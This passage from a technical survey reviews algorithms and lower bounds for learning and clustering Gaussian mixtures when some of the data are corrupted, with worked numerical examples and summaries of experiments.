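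For a general mixture, the algorithm first assigns each sample to the rough component under which it is most likely. Many of these assignments are wrong because the components overlap, so the algorithm then tries every way of recombining the resulting pieces into groups. At least one grouping misplaces only an Õ(ε) fraction of the samples, and a linear change of coordinates can put its groups in regular form.

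### The conditions, and whether later work removes them

The theorem requires every weight to be at least a constant, which may depend on k. It also requires every component's variance in every direction to lie between a negative and a positive power of log(1/ε). This is much stricter than the 2020 condition, which allowed powers of d/ε. At ε = 10^(−6), log(1/ε) is about 14, so a component with variance 10^(−6) in some direction would meet the 2020 condition but would meet this one only if the allowed exponent were large.

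Liu and Moitra say that density estimation doesn't need the condition on weights, but their algorithm does because it begins by estimating components. The number of samples is polynomial in d/ε, with an exponent that depends on k and the minimum weight. These conditions don't exclude parallel pancakes of moderate thickness, so the evidence that fast algorithms need d^Ω(k) samples applies here too.

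If computing time doesn't matter, none of the conditions are necessary, because the compression-based learner outputs a k-GMM with error 10ε + α for any weights and covariances. This leaves open whether a fast algorithm can do the same.

In one dimension, *Robust Model Selection and Nearly-Proper Learning for GMMs* (Liu, Li and Moitra, 2021) achieves error Õ(ε) for arbitrary mixtures of k Gaussians, with no conditions on weights or variances. The algorithm uses about k/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in k and 1/ε. Its output is a Gaussian mixture, but it can have more than k components, up to k times a power of log(k/ε). By comparison, placing a Gaussian bump on each sample would take about k/ε² components, which is 50,000 for k = 5 and ε = 0.01.

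The method works because a few Gaussians can approximate a mixture of many similar ones. If all components have comparable means and variances, about log(1/ε) Taylor coefficients describe each density to within ε. A mixture corresponds to a weighted average of these coefficient lists. By a theorem of Carathéodory, any average of points in ℓ dimensions is also an average of at most ℓ + 1 of them. About log(1/ε) Gaussians therefore suffice for such a mixture, even if it has thousands of components. The algorithm reduces the general case to this one by multiplying the density by Gaussian-shaped windows that isolate one part of it at a time. In 100 dimensions, a Taylor series up to degree 14 has about 3 × 10^17 coefficients, so the same argument would no longer give a small bound on the number of Gaussians needed.

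Liu and colleagues conjecture that finding exactly k Gaussians in time polynomial in k is computationally hard, even in one dimension. This would still allow a fast algorithm for fixed k, and earlier proper methods in one dimension run in time exponential in k.

In 2026, He and Cheng avoided the system of polynomial equations in high dimension, but only for clean data, a known common covariance and means within a fixed distance of the origin. They use selected Hermite moments to find a subspace whose dimension depends only on k (up to 8 for two components and 38 for three), then search for a k-GMM inside it by trying every mixture on a grid. They need no minimum weight or separation, but for three components the search may involve about n^58 candidates for n samples. They don't analyse what happens when an adversary corrupts the estimates that define the subspace.

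For components of arbitrary shape in high dimension, there appears to be no fast robust algorithm that outputs a k-GMM with error Õ(ε), and none that achieves this error without conditions on the weights and variances. Bakshi and colleagues' algorithm outputs a k-GMM without those conditions, but its error is ε raised to a power that shrinks as k grows.

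## Kinds of mixture that cost less than the worst case (2021 to 2026)

The evidence that fast algorithms need d^Ω(k) samples comes almost entirely from parallel pancakes. The components of these mixtures share one covariance, so requiring equal covariances doesn't rule them out. Requiring spherical components or all-zero means does, and pancakes are much easier to detect when the covariance is shared and no weights are tiny. For each of these three cases, there are now algorithms whose complexity grows far more slowly than d^k when the components are well separated. Most of these algorithms assume uncorrupted data.

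### Spherical components

If every component has variance 1 in every direction, the mixture has no hidden flat direction. The 2017 algorithms for this case are slow at gaps near √(log k) because they write out moments of degree about log k. The algorithm in Li and Liu's *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* avoids writing them out. For any fixed c > 0, it clusters at a gap of order (log k)^(1/2+c) with a number of samples and steps polynomial in d and k.

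To decide whether two samples came from the same component, the algorithm subtracts one from the other and divides by √2. If they did, the result is a standard Gaussian sample. If not, it comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ has length at least Δ/√2, where Δ is the smallest distance between component means. The degree-t Hermite polynomials of such a sample average to the products of t coordinates of μ. These d^t averages form a tensor of length |μ|^t, while chance fluctuations in any one direction of tensor space are only about √(t!).

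A rough calculation shows how large t must be. If t = C·log k/log log k, then √(t!) is about k^(C/2). At a gap of (log k)^(1/2+c), the signal is about k^(C/2 + Cc), which is larger than √(t!) by a factor of k^(Cc). Choosing a constant C of order 1/c makes this factor any fixed power of k. At a gap of √(log k), the factor disappears, so this choice of t no longer works.

With d = 100 and t = 6, the tensor has 10^12 entries. Li and Liu replace the Hermite polynomials with random ones that have the same average and whose value is a sum of relatively few products of t vectors. Each product takes only td = 600 numbers to store. They also project onto the space spanned by the true tensors to remove noise from other directions. They build this projection one degree at a time, extending the previous projection by one coordinate index and keeping the leading eigenvectors of a moderately sized matrix.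 Ten components have 45 pairs, so each stage stores about 200,000 numbers, while the full degree-six projection would have 45 trillion.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, extend this technique and reach the optimal gap of order √(log k), provided the largest gap is at most a constant times the smallest. They expect that Li and Liu's recursive clustering argument would remove this condition. Their method also gives density estimates for overlapping components in time polynomial in d, k and 1/α, if all the means lie in a ball of radius O(√(log k)). Without that restriction, the fastest earlier method took time (k/α)^O(log² k), times a power of d. Do and Dao also require the means to lie in a ball.

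### How large the polynomial has to be

Li and Liu's bound is polynomial, but its exponent includes a large constant that their proof doesn't specify. Three papers from 2026 give evidence about how small any fast method could make the exponent. All three study clean data with spherical components, and estimators that are low-degree polynomials in the data, with degree at most a power of log n for n samples. The task is to decide whether two given samples come from the same component.

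For many problems, such polynomials do as well as the best known fast algorithms. A recent paper disproved the standard form of the conjecture that this holds across a broad class of problems, so a lower bound of this kind proves a limit only for polynomials, though it is still evidence that other fast algorithms face the same limit.

With unlimited time, about dk/log k samples are enough to cluster at a gap of order √(log k). Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension*, place 2k centers at k perpendicular vectors of equal length and at their opposites. In k dimensions, the second moments of this mixture are the same in every direction, so methods based on the covariance matrix don't help separate the clusters. Low-degree polynomials fail when the squared gap is below min(k/n^(1/4), √k), up to logarithmic factors. If the gap is only logarithmic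 in k, they need about k⁴ samples. For k = 1,000, that is 10^12 samples, while a method with unlimited time needs on the order of a million. Carpentier and Verzelen also give a fast algorithm that matches the bound on these mixtures when d = k.

When there are many more groups than dimensions, the centers can be chosen so that higher moments are uninformative too. In *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) take k = (d + 1)^m centers from an error-correcting code and add their negatives. Moments up to order 2m + 1 then reveal nothing about the groups, and low-degree polynomials need about k²d^(3/2) samples at a logarithmic gap. The proof is for data with binary coordinates, and a reduction extends the hardness to Gaussians with a gap smaller by a factor of about √(log n).

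Random centers are harder still when k is a large enough power of d. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) studies centers that are themselves Gaussian. Moments of order q help only if d^(q/2) is at least k, because otherwise chance variation among the centers hides the signal. For d = 10,000 and k = 100,000, second moments fall short because d is less than k, but third moments suffice because d^(3/2) is 10^6. Once q is high enough, low-degree polynomials need about k²d^(q/2) samples at a gap that grows more slowly than any power of k. In this example they need about 10^16 samples, while a slow method needs about 10^8. The earlier low-degree bound, dk², gave 10^14.

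This number of samples is also enough for low-degree polynomials, up to factors smaller than any power of k, unless k is exactly a power of √d. The comparison with the code-based mixture suggests that exact moment matching is not the source of the difficulty in clustering. The first informative moments of that mixture contain a few large entries, which are easy to find, whereas random centers change every entry slightly. Carpentier and Verzelen conjecture that k³d samples are enough for any arrangement of centers. If so, spherical clustering needs a great many samples when k is large, but the exponent in the sample count doesn't grow with k.

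### Dividing out the shape of a component

*Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the need for a gap of about √(log k) comes from the Gaussian shape and doesn't apply to mixtures in general.

They assume that every component is a shifted copy of one known distribution. The characteristic function of the mixture is then

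φ(u) · [w_1 exp(iμ_1·u) + … + w_k exp(iμ_k·u)],

where φ is the characteristic function of the unshifted distribution. Dividing by φ leaves a sum of k pure waves whose frequencies are the means, and finding a few frequencies in a noisy signal is a standard problem. Kalavasis and colleagues developed a version that is fast in high dimension.

The division also magnifies sampling error. Telling apart two means that differ by 0.5 requires values of u around 6, where the two waves are out of phase. For a standard Gaussian, φ(6) is e^(−18), so dividing by it multiplies the error by about 66 million. For a Laplace distribution of the same variance, which has a sharp peak, φ(6) is 1/19, so the error grows only 19-fold. The method therefore doesn't work for Gaussians, but it learns Laplace mixtures with a number of samples polynomial in d, k, 1/α and the inverse of the smallest gap, even when the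 components overlap almost completely.

Kalavasis and colleagues also construct pairs of mixtures that this method can distinguish efficiently but whose first log k moments agree so closely that moment methods need more than polynomially many samples. The method adds less in practice for Gaussian mixtures. If some components are Laplace and others Gaussian, the Fourier step can find the Laplace means, and a sum-of-squares (SoS) program can then find the Gaussian means, which must still be well separated from each other and from the Laplace means. The mixture results assume clean data. The paper allows outliers only when estimating the mean of a single distribution, and only if the adversary chooses them without seeing the noise.

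### A shared covariance without tiny weights

Algorithms for spherical mixtures assume that the covariance is known. If the components share an unknown covariance, pancakes are possible again, but how closely their mixture can resemble a Gaussian depends on the weights. Buhai and Steurer proved that a mixture of pancakes with weights of at least w_min can match only O(log(1/w_min)) moments of a Gaussian.

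Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on pancakes, give a short argument for equal weights, which extends to any w_min. Treat the pancakes as points on a line (their common thickness doesn't affect how many moments match). If f is a nonnegative function, its largest value on the points is at most its average divided by w_min. The average of f² is therefore at most the square of the average of f, divided by w_min. For f(x) = x^(2t), this gives

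E[x^(4t)] ≤ (E[x^(2t)])² / w_min.

For a standard Gaussian, E[x^(4t)] is 3 times the square of E[x^(2t)] at t = 1, 11.7 times at t = 2, 46 times at t = 3 and 184 times at t = 4. This ratio roughly quadruples each time t increases by 1, so it passes 1/w_min when t is of order log(1/w_min), and from then on the moments can't all match.

When k = 8, eight points with unrestricted weights can match 15 moments. With equal weights, they can't match the first eight, because the inequality fails at t = 2, where 11.7 is more than 8. The equally weighted points ±0.10, ±0.43, ±0.60 and ±1.855 match the first five up to rounding. At d = 100, d^k is 10^16, while d^(log k) is d³, or one million, if we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore constants.

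That comparison describes growth rates, but constants matter at this size. For mixtures of this kind, the clustering proof of Anderson and colleagues uses moments up to order 20·log(1/w_min), which is about 42 for eight equal components, whereas moments of order 16 are enough to detect any eight pancakes. By this measure, the proof improves on the worst case only when k is above about 35.

### From a telltale moment to a clustering

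To find which samples belong together, Buhai and Steurer look for a direction along which two components are far apart relative to their spread, because a moment that differs from a Gaussian's is not enough to identify the groups. Their test compares the r-th root of the r-th moment at two values of r. For a Gaussian, this root grows like √r, from 1.8 at r = 8 to 3.5 at r = 32, a factor of 1.9. For a variable that takes eight equally likely values, it can grow by a factor of at most 8^(1/8), or 1.3, over the same range, because the largest value dominates both moments.

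The algorithm applies this test to differences between pairs of samples. Along a direction that separates two components, the largest gap between means dominates and the root hardly grows, while along other directions the Gaussian noise makes it grow. Searching every direction would take exponential time, so Buhai and Steurer use an SoS program. They extract a polynomial from its solution because they couldn't extract a single direction. The polynomial is typically much larger for a pair of samples from two particular components than for a pair from the same component. A root of the polynomial behaves like a distance, and the algorithm uses it to split the samples into two groups.

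With clean data, this takes (d/w_min)^O(log(1/w_min)) samples. The components need to be only a constant times √(log(1/w_min)) standard deviations apart, close to the smallest gap at which clustering is possible. Each side of the split contains 99% of the samples from at least one component, but the split may cut through any of the others, so repeating it doesn't produce a full clustering. Buhai and Steurer obtain a full clustering only in special cases, such as when all the means lie on a line.

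Anderson and colleagues obtain a full clustering in general, but they require a far larger gap between components. Their method uses d^O(log(1/w_min)) samples and d^O(log²(1/w_min)) time, each multiplied by factors that don't depend on d. Improving on the worst case in this way requires some separation, because without it Bui's lower bound of d/α^(4k) samples for finding the means applies even to slow methods. Estimating the shared covariance to accuracy α takes d/α^(2k) samples.

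Equal weights can't bring the complexity down to a fixed power of d for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, because the d^Ω(log k) bound for equal weights applies even to telling k equal pancakes from a Gaussian. The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs a design, which is a set of k equally weighted points that match Ω(log k) moments.

An existing theorem bounds the number of points a design needs. The bound depends on how large the ratio of a polynomial's maximum to the absolute value of its minimum can be, among polynomials of degree t with average zero. On the whole real line this ratio can be infinite (x² − 1 is never below −1 but has no upper limit). Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore replace the Gaussian with a distribution that has the same first t moments but lies on an interval of length O(√t). For this distribution the ratio is at most 2^O(t), so 2^O(t) points are enough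 to match t moments.

They also show that one tiny weight increases the complexity less than the bound in terms of w_min suggests. Suppose k′ of the weights are arbitrary and the others are equal. Multiplying f by a polynomial that is zero at the k′ unrestricted points removes them from the inequality, and the mixture can match only O(k′ + log k) moments. If seven of eight pancakes have equal weights and the last has weight one in a million, the exponent in d^(log(1/w_min)) is about 20, but k′ + log k is only 4. The resulting test also needs about (log k)/w_min samples, which is a few million here. It only decides whether the data are pancakes or a Gaussian, and doesn't cluster them.

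### Components centered at zero

If all the means are zero, the fourth moments distinguish the mixture from a single Gaussian, even when some weights are tiny. Suppose the components have variances σ_i² along some line, with a weighted average of 1. The fourth moment along that line is three times the weighted average of σ_i⁴, which equals the Gaussian value of 3 only if every variance is 1. If half the population has variance 0.5 and half has 1.5, the fourth moment is 3.75.

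Using this in d dimensions is harder than it looks. The obvious approach is to arrange the fourth moments in a matrix and read off the covariances from its eigenvectors. But the fourth moment for coordinates a, b, c and d of a zero-mean Gaussian is

Σ(a,b)Σ(c,d) + Σ(a,c)Σ(b,d) + Σ(a,d)Σ(b,c),

and the data reveal only the sum of the three terms. Anderson and colleagues point out that this mixing can defeat the eigenvector method even for two components. Searching directly for directions with a large fourth moment doesn't help either, since there can be exponentially many that differ substantially.

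Anderson and colleagues search for the uninteresting directions instead. They rescale the data so that the whole mixture has variance 1 in every direction, then look for vectors v that every component's covariance leaves unchanged. They require the fourth moment along v to match a Gaussian's, and they add a condition on its second derivatives to rule out directions where a component has variance 1 but its covariance still changes v. For example, a component with variance 1.5 along one axis and 0.5 along another has variance exactly 1 along the diagonal between them.

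A second SoS program then looks for vectors perpendicular to all the uninteresting ones. These vectors lie close to a subspace whose dimension doesn't depend on d. An existing algorithm first separates any components whose covariances differ greatly in Frobenius norm, so each remaining component's variance can be far from 1 in only a limited number of directions. For example, if a component's covariance is at Frobenius distance 10 from the identity, its variance can differ from 1 by 0.5 or more in at most 400 mutually perpendicular directions, regardless of d. The full algorithm searches the small subspace for a direction that separates two components, splits the data along it and repeats.

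All the SoS proofs in this argument have constant degree, so the sample count and running time are a fixed power of d, times a factor that depends on w_min. The result covers subspace clustering if every subspace passes through the origin. The same method also works when the components share a covariance, using O(log(1/w_min)) moments instead of four.

### How much corruption these results allow

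In the table, f stands for very large functions of 1/w_min, not always the same one, and γ for the smallest gap between means.

| Kind of mixture | Result | Samples | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, gap (log k)^(1/2+c) | *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* | polynomial in d and k | clean data only |
| Shifted copies of a Laplace-like distribution | Kalavasis and colleagues | polynomial in d, k, 1/α and 1/γ | clean data only |
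| Shared covariance, separates at least one pair | Buhai and Steurer | (d/w_min)^O(log(1/w_min)) | clean data only |
| Shared covariance, full clustering | Anderson and colleagues | d^O(log(1/w_min)) · f | ε up to 1/f |
| Zero means, full clustering | Anderson and colleagues | d^O(1) · f | ε up to 1/f |

The tolerance in the last two rows doesn't depend on d, but it is extremely small. The introduction to the June 2026 version of Anderson and colleagues' paper states only that ε must be much smaller than w_min. The full theorems require 1/ε to be at least a function of the form exp(exp(x²)), where x = 1/w_min and the inner exponent also has logarithmic factors. For three equal components, ignoring those factors and the constants, ε would have to be below about 10^(−3519), a condition that no real data set with even one bad sample meets.

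The same function sets a minimum for the separation. Mixtures whose groups lie in different subspaces meet this minimum automatically, but few others would. The factor multiplying the power of d is even larger, at least triply exponential in roughly 1/w_min².

These numbers come from the repeated splitting. In the proof for zero means, a split can turn an error of ε into one of order ε^(1/(4k^(2k))), and for three components that exponent is 1/2,916. Where the theorems apply, the final clustering is accurate. The introduction bounds the misclassified fraction of each cluster by a constant times (k/w_min)·max(ε, k^(−k)), which is about four in a million for eight equal components.

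A better analysis could probably tolerate more corruption, but only up to a limit when the components share a covariance, because outliers can supply the missing light components. If the lower bounds for pancakes hold for all fast algorithms, then for large k the advantage of equal weights must disappear by the time ε reaches 1/k^100. The complexity of clustering these mixtures is unknown for ε between 1/k^100 and the far smaller level that Anderson and colleagues can handle.

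## Outliers that outnumber a small component, and tests on data (2018 to 2026)

Once ε reaches w_min, outliers can look like the smallest component, so no algorithm can reliably return exactly the k true means. An algorithm can still return a slightly longer list that contains an estimate of each true mean.

### Estimating a mean when most samples are bad

In list-decodable mean estimation, only a fraction β ≤ 1/2 of the samples come from the true distribution, and the rest can be anything. The rest may form about 1/β − 1 copies of the true distribution with different means, so a single estimate can't be enough. The algorithm returns a list of on the order of 1/β candidates, at least one of which must be close to the true mean.

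For a Gaussian with identity covariance, the best possible error with a list of reasonable length is of order √log(1/β). To see why, suppose that β = 0.01 and the data look exactly like one standard Gaussian. A group with 1% of the samples, centered 1.5 from the origin, would fit almost entirely inside this cloud, because only about 1% of the group's samples would fall where the group alone is denser than the whole cloud. The group could lie in any direction from the origin, and high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart. A short list would therefore miss most of the possible locations of the true mean.

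Fast algorithms approach this limit by using higher moments. Using moments up to order t gives an error of order √t · β^(−1/t), with sample count and running time polynomial in d^t and β^(−t). For β = 0.01, ignoring constants, the error bound is 14 with t = 2, 6.3 with t = 4 and 5.0 with t = 8. A statistical query (SQ) lower bound in the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart suggests that an error of order β^(−1/t) requires time d^Ω(t).

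### What direct use costs

For any one component of a mixture, the others count as outliers, so running the algorithm once with β = w_min gives a list of size on the order of 1/w_min that contains an estimate of every mean. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that this loses accuracy in two ways.

The first loss affects large components. In the earlier example with a 90% group, a 5% group and 5% outliers, the filter would miss the small group but find the large group's mean to within about 0.15, ignoring constants. List-decoding with β = 0.05 only guarantees finding each group's mean to within about 1.7.

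The algorithm also estimates small components less accurately, because it counts all the other components as outliers. With 1,000 equal components and outliers that make up as much of the data as one component, applying the algorithm directly gives an error of order √log(1,001), or about 2.6, and this bound grows with the number of components k. If one could first remove the other 999 components, half of the remaining samples would be clean and the error would be bounded by a constant.

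### Separating first, then guessing the weight

The algorithm of Dmitriev and colleagues avoids both losses when the components are well separated. It assumes that an adversary only adds outliers and that every component has identity covariance, though a more general version requires only bounded moments. The weights and ε are unknown, but the algorithm needs a lower bound on the weights, which takes the place of w_min below. The weights here are shares of the corrupted data, so they and ε sum to 1.

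The outer stage splits the data into sets that each contain at most one true component, apart from a few stray samples:

1. Run list-decoding with β = w_min to get a long list of rough candidate means.
2. Around each candidate, collect the samples within a radius of order √log(1/w_min), and also those within three times that radius.
3. Among the candidates whose larger set has at most twice as many samples as the smaller, choose the one with the largest smaller set. Output its larger set, delete its smaller set from the data, and repeat.
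4. If no candidate passes this test, output all remaining samples as one set.

Even clean samples are about √d from their own mean, so the algorithm measures these radii only along the lines joining pairs of candidates.

If the smaller set contains more than a negligible part of a component, the larger set contains nearly all of that component. Deleting the smaller set therefore can't destroy a component that the algorithm hasn't already output. The output sets may overlap, but their sizes sum to at most n + O(εn). If a significant number of samples remain at step 4, at least 40% of them are outliers, so handling them together adds few unnecessary candidates.

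The inner stage estimates the mean within each set, where the component's share is still unknown. It can't estimate that share directly, because a cluster of outliers may look just like a component. Instead, it runs list-decoding with many guesses for the share and labels each candidate with the guess that produced it. It then checks the candidates from the largest guess to the smallest, keeping one only if it is far enough from those already kept and has nearly as many samples around it as its guess implies. The list stays short because each surviving candidate needs its own samples. If a component makes up almost all of its set, a robust method for a single Gaussian then refines the estimate.

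### The guarantee and its lower bound

For means at least a constant times √log(1/w_min) apart, the list has k + O(ε/w_min) entries. This is optimal up to the constant in the second term. The error for component i depends on its share w_i/(w_i + ε) of the samples that remain when the other components are gone. (The exact formula adds w_min² to the denominator to allow for stray samples.)

- If outliers outnumber the component, the error is of order √log((w_i + ε)/w_i).
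- If the two are comparable, the error is at most a constant.
- If outliers make up at most a thousandth of the remaining samples, the error is of order r√log(1/r), where r is their share. This is the filter's error for a single Gaussian.

Dmitriev and colleagues prove that the first bound is optimal by turning any algorithm for mixtures into one for list-decoding. They take data from a hard list-decoding problem, add k − 1 Gaussians at known, distant locations, and run the mixture algorithm. Deleting the candidates near the known means leaves a list that solves the original problem. An algorithm with an error of smaller order must therefore output a number of extra candidates that is exponential in d or grows faster than any fixed power of (w_i + ε)/w_i.

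These guarantees require a number of samples polynomial in d^t and w_min^(−t), with t of order log(1/w_min). If the components aren't separated, the inner stage alone gives an error of order √log(1/w_i) with a list of size of order 1/w_min. This error bound is still smaller for larger components, but the algorithm again treats other components as outliers.

### Simulations with false clusters

Dmitriev and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, with seven clusters whose weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.02 and whose means were at least 40 apart. Outliers made up 12% of the data. In one attack, they formed three false clusters near the smallest true one. Each false cluster had 400 points, and the true one had 200. In another attack, the false clusters were stretched along a line. A third attack used a single broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as all the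 clean data.

Ignoring constants, the theory gives a list of about 13 entries for these weights, compared with 50 for direct list-decoding. The predicted error for the smallest cluster falls only from 2.0 to 1.4. The tests compared the largest error in any cluster's mean at a fixed list length, such as ten, which is enough for seven true clusters and three false ones.

The two-stage method had smaller errors than direct list-decoding and needed a shorter list to reach a given error. It also did better than k-means and a robust version of it. DBSCAN, an older method that groups points in dense regions, performed about as well, although it has no guarantee for this problem. The results were similar when the clusters had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The paper gives the errors only in charts.

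Another test measured how a cautious lower bound on cluster weight affects accuracy. The data had three true clusters, with weights 0.045, 0.2 and 0.2, and 56% outliers. As the assumed minimum weight fell from 0.2 to 0.02, direct list-decoding estimated a large cluster's mean less accurately. The two-stage method's error stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts.

The implementation differs from the theorem's version in using a faster list-decoding routine and omitting the final refinement for large components. Dmitriev and colleagues tuned its seven parameters beforehand by comparing about 250 configurations on the experimental setup. Someone with real data could not tune them this way, because the true component means would be unknown. One experiment with one type of attack took about five minutes on a 128-core cluster.

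### Lloyd's algorithm with medians

Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means clustering, assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats. A single distant outlier can move a center arbitrarily far. Jana, Yang and Kulkarni (2023) replace the mean with the coordinate-wise median in *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees*. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2026.

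They still assign points by Euclidean distance, even though the median pairs more naturally with the sum of absolute coordinate differences. For round Gaussian clusters, that sum puts the boundary between clusters in the wrong place. In a simulation with centers at (−5, 6) and (5, −6) and a standard deviation of 10, it mislabelled 23.3% of the points even with the true centers, compared with 21.8% for Euclidean distance.

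The theorem covers clusters whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. An adversary may add outliers after seeing the data, as long as there are fewer outliers than points in the smallest cluster. After two rounds, the fraction of clean points with wrong labels is at most about exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)), where Δ is the smallest gap between centers and σ is the noise level in each coordinate. No method can improve the constant 8, even on clean data.

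The conditions are demanding, however. The starting centers must be less than about Δ/2 from the true ones, or the starting labels must be right for more than half of each cluster. The gap must also satisfy

Δ/(2σ) > C√(d/(δ·w_min)),

where C is an unspecified constant and the outliers number 1 − δ times the size of the smallest cluster. For d = 100, w_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the centers have to be about 89C standard deviations apart. The factor √d comes from the coordinate-wise median. Jana and colleagues suggest first projecting the data onto k dimensions to replace d with k, but they don't work out the details. They also leave open how to find a good starting point when there are outliers, the subject of *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (2024).

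Outliers must be far rarer for accurate centers than for accurate labels. The paper's near-optimal error bound for the centers allows only on the order of log n outliers among n samples. For n = 10,000, log n is about 9.

Jana and colleagues simulated four clusters of 100 points in 10 dimensions with up to 80 outliers, repeating each setup 5,000 times. Ordinary k-means did well when there were few outliers or when they stayed close to the clean data. The median-based method mislabelled fewer points than k-means when there were many widely scattered outliers. The centers lay on a sphere of radius 5 and σ was 2, so Δ/(2σ) was typically below 2, while √(d/w_min) alone is 6.3. The method therefore worked on data that the theorem probably doesn't cover.

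They also used two public data sets that describe each character by 16 numbers. In one test, the clean data were 100 examples each of the letters A, C and F, and the outliers were up to 80 other letters, either all Js or a mixture. The median-based method had the lowest error throughout, even with no outliers. In the other test, on the handwritten digits 0, 2 and 5, it also had the lowest error except with more than 70 outliers drawn from a mixture of other digits. The outliers in both tests were real characters from the wrong classes, which are a milder challenge than points chosen to do as much damage as possible. The error rates appear in charts, as in the list-decoding experiments.

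### Reweighting the moment equations

*Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (Zhang and Singer, 2026) allows components to have different covariances, provided each covariance has low rank before known Gaussian noise is added. The method starts from a guess for the parameters and improves it step by step until the mixture's moments match those of the data. Each sample contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would move the parameters.

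The method applies the filter's principle to these gradients instead of the samples. It repeatedly finds the directions with the largest variance and reduces the weight of samples that are extreme in those directions, instead of deleting them. This takes less computation than working with the moments. For two components with rank-2 covariances in five dimensions, the moments up to degree four have 780 entries, while the mixture has 32 parameters.

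The theorem allows strong contamination with ε below 1/3, and outliers contribute an error of order √ε for small ε. But it is a local result, which assumes that the optimisation ends near the true parameters and that the moments determine the parameters well there. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm gets there from an arbitrary starting point.

Zhang and Singer first tested the reweighting step alone, on 600 artificial gradients with all outliers in one direction. Up to ε = 0.4, the error was within 0.0001 of the error from averaging only the clean gradients. The method needs a value for ε, and too low a value increases the error. With 10% outliers and an assumed ε of 0.05, the error was 0.42 instead of 0.086, because the algorithm couldn't discard enough weight to remove all the outliers. Overestimating ε, up to 0.20, made almost no difference.

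The test on mixtures used 1,000 samples from two components in five dimensions. Outliers from a broad Gaussian with standard deviation 4 replaced some of the clean samples. A detailed example has ε = 0.1, but the paper doesn't state ε for the repeated trials. The table gives average relative errors over five trials without the additional noise.

| Data and method | Weights | Means | Covariances |
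|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, either method | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Outliers, ordinary moment matching | 1.15 | 1.52 | 38.5 |
| Outliers, with reweighting | 0.07 | 0.52 | 2.46 |

Reweighting restores the accuracy of the weights and greatly reduces the other errors, but the covariance estimates are still poor. An error of 2.46 means the estimate is off by about two and a half times the size of the true covariance. The true centers lie 5 units from the origin, so an error of 0.52 puts the estimated centers about 2.6 units off. Zhang and Singer also compared their method with expectation–maximisation, the usual way to fit a mixture by maximum likelihood. Their method was clearly more accurate when the outliers filled a box to one side of the data, but had no decisive advantage with the broad Gaussian outliers.

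### Machines that send false results

When data are spread over many machines, each machine can fit its own mixture and send only the estimated components to a central server. Some machines may send false estimates because of a fault or an attack. The server must also match components across machines, since each machine may list them in a different order.

An earlier method, distance-filtered mixture reduction, accepts or rejects each machine's submitted mixture as a whole. For each submission, it finds the smallest ball centered there that contains half of all the submissions. It picks the submission with the smallest such ball, then combines all the submissions within a somewhat larger ball around the same center. This requires more than half of the machines to be entirely correct.

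Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions*, filter each component separately. Their method tries every machine's mixture as a template and assigns each submitted component to the nearest template component. For each template component, it finds the radius that contains half as many estimates as there are machines. It picks the template with the smallest total radius, discards estimates too far from it, and averages the rest.

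Suppose 100 machines each estimate three components and, for each component, a separate group of 33 sends a false estimate. Only one machine is then entirely correct, but each component still has 67 correct estimates. The earlier method has no guarantee in this case. Zhang and colleagues require a majority of correct estimates for every component and at least one entirely correct machine.

They use a small example to show that majorities alone aren't enough. Suppose three machines send the components {x, b, c}, {a, x, c} and {a, b, x}. The truth could be {a, b, c}, with x replacing a different component on each machine. It could also be {a, b, x}, with c replacing a on the first machine and b on the second. In both cases, at least two machines send each true component. Requiring at least one machine to have every component right rules out {a, b, c}, but {a, c, x} and {b, c, x} still fit as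 well as {a, b, x}. The theorem therefore needs further conditions, which limit the number and concentration of false estimates.

The error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of samples, if false estimates don't gather near the true values and there are no more machines than samples per machine. A server that knew which estimates were correct would achieve the same rate. In simulations with Gaussian mixtures, the method was nearly as accurate as such a server, while filtering out whole machines could be much less accurate. The method also kept a high clustering accuracy on the CWRU bearing data, an industrial data set, as the rate of false components increased. The theorem doesn't cover the penalised likelihood used in the local fits for Gaussian mixtures.

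This form of corruption differs from an ε fraction of bad samples. If 49 of 100 machines are entirely corrupted, the theorem can still apply, even though almost half of the data may be worthless. But if every machine holds 10,000 samples and one sample on each machine is bad, the theorem does not apply, because no machine has clean data even though ε is 0.0001.

### Distance from the general theorems

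None of these experiments tested the algorithms of Liu and Moitra or of Bakshi and colleagues, which handle arbitrary overlapping components. The methods they did test rely on assumptions that those algorithms avoid.

| Method | What it assumes | Corruption allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues | separated components with identity covariance | added outliers, which may outnumber small components |
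| Jana and colleagues | a gap that grows with √d, and a good starting point | fewer added outliers than points in the smallest cluster |
| Zhang and Singer | low-rank covariances, and optimisation that ends near the truth | any replacement of fewer than a third of the samples |
| Zhang and colleagues | clean data behind every correct estimate | false estimates from a minority of machines for each component, with one machine entirely correct |

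Zhang and Singer's setting is the closest to the general one because it has unequal covariances and strong contamination. But their theorem assumes that the search reaches the right neighborhood, and finding that neighborhood without a starting point is a large part of what the general algorithms do.

Liu and Moitra's 2020 algorithm would need a lot of computation even for Zhang and Singer's small test problem, which has two components in five dimensions. The first 14 Hermite moments have only 11,627 distinct entries, which a computer can handle easily. But the algorithm also has to guess ten numbers, and trying just ten values for each would require solving ten billion sum-of-squares programs.
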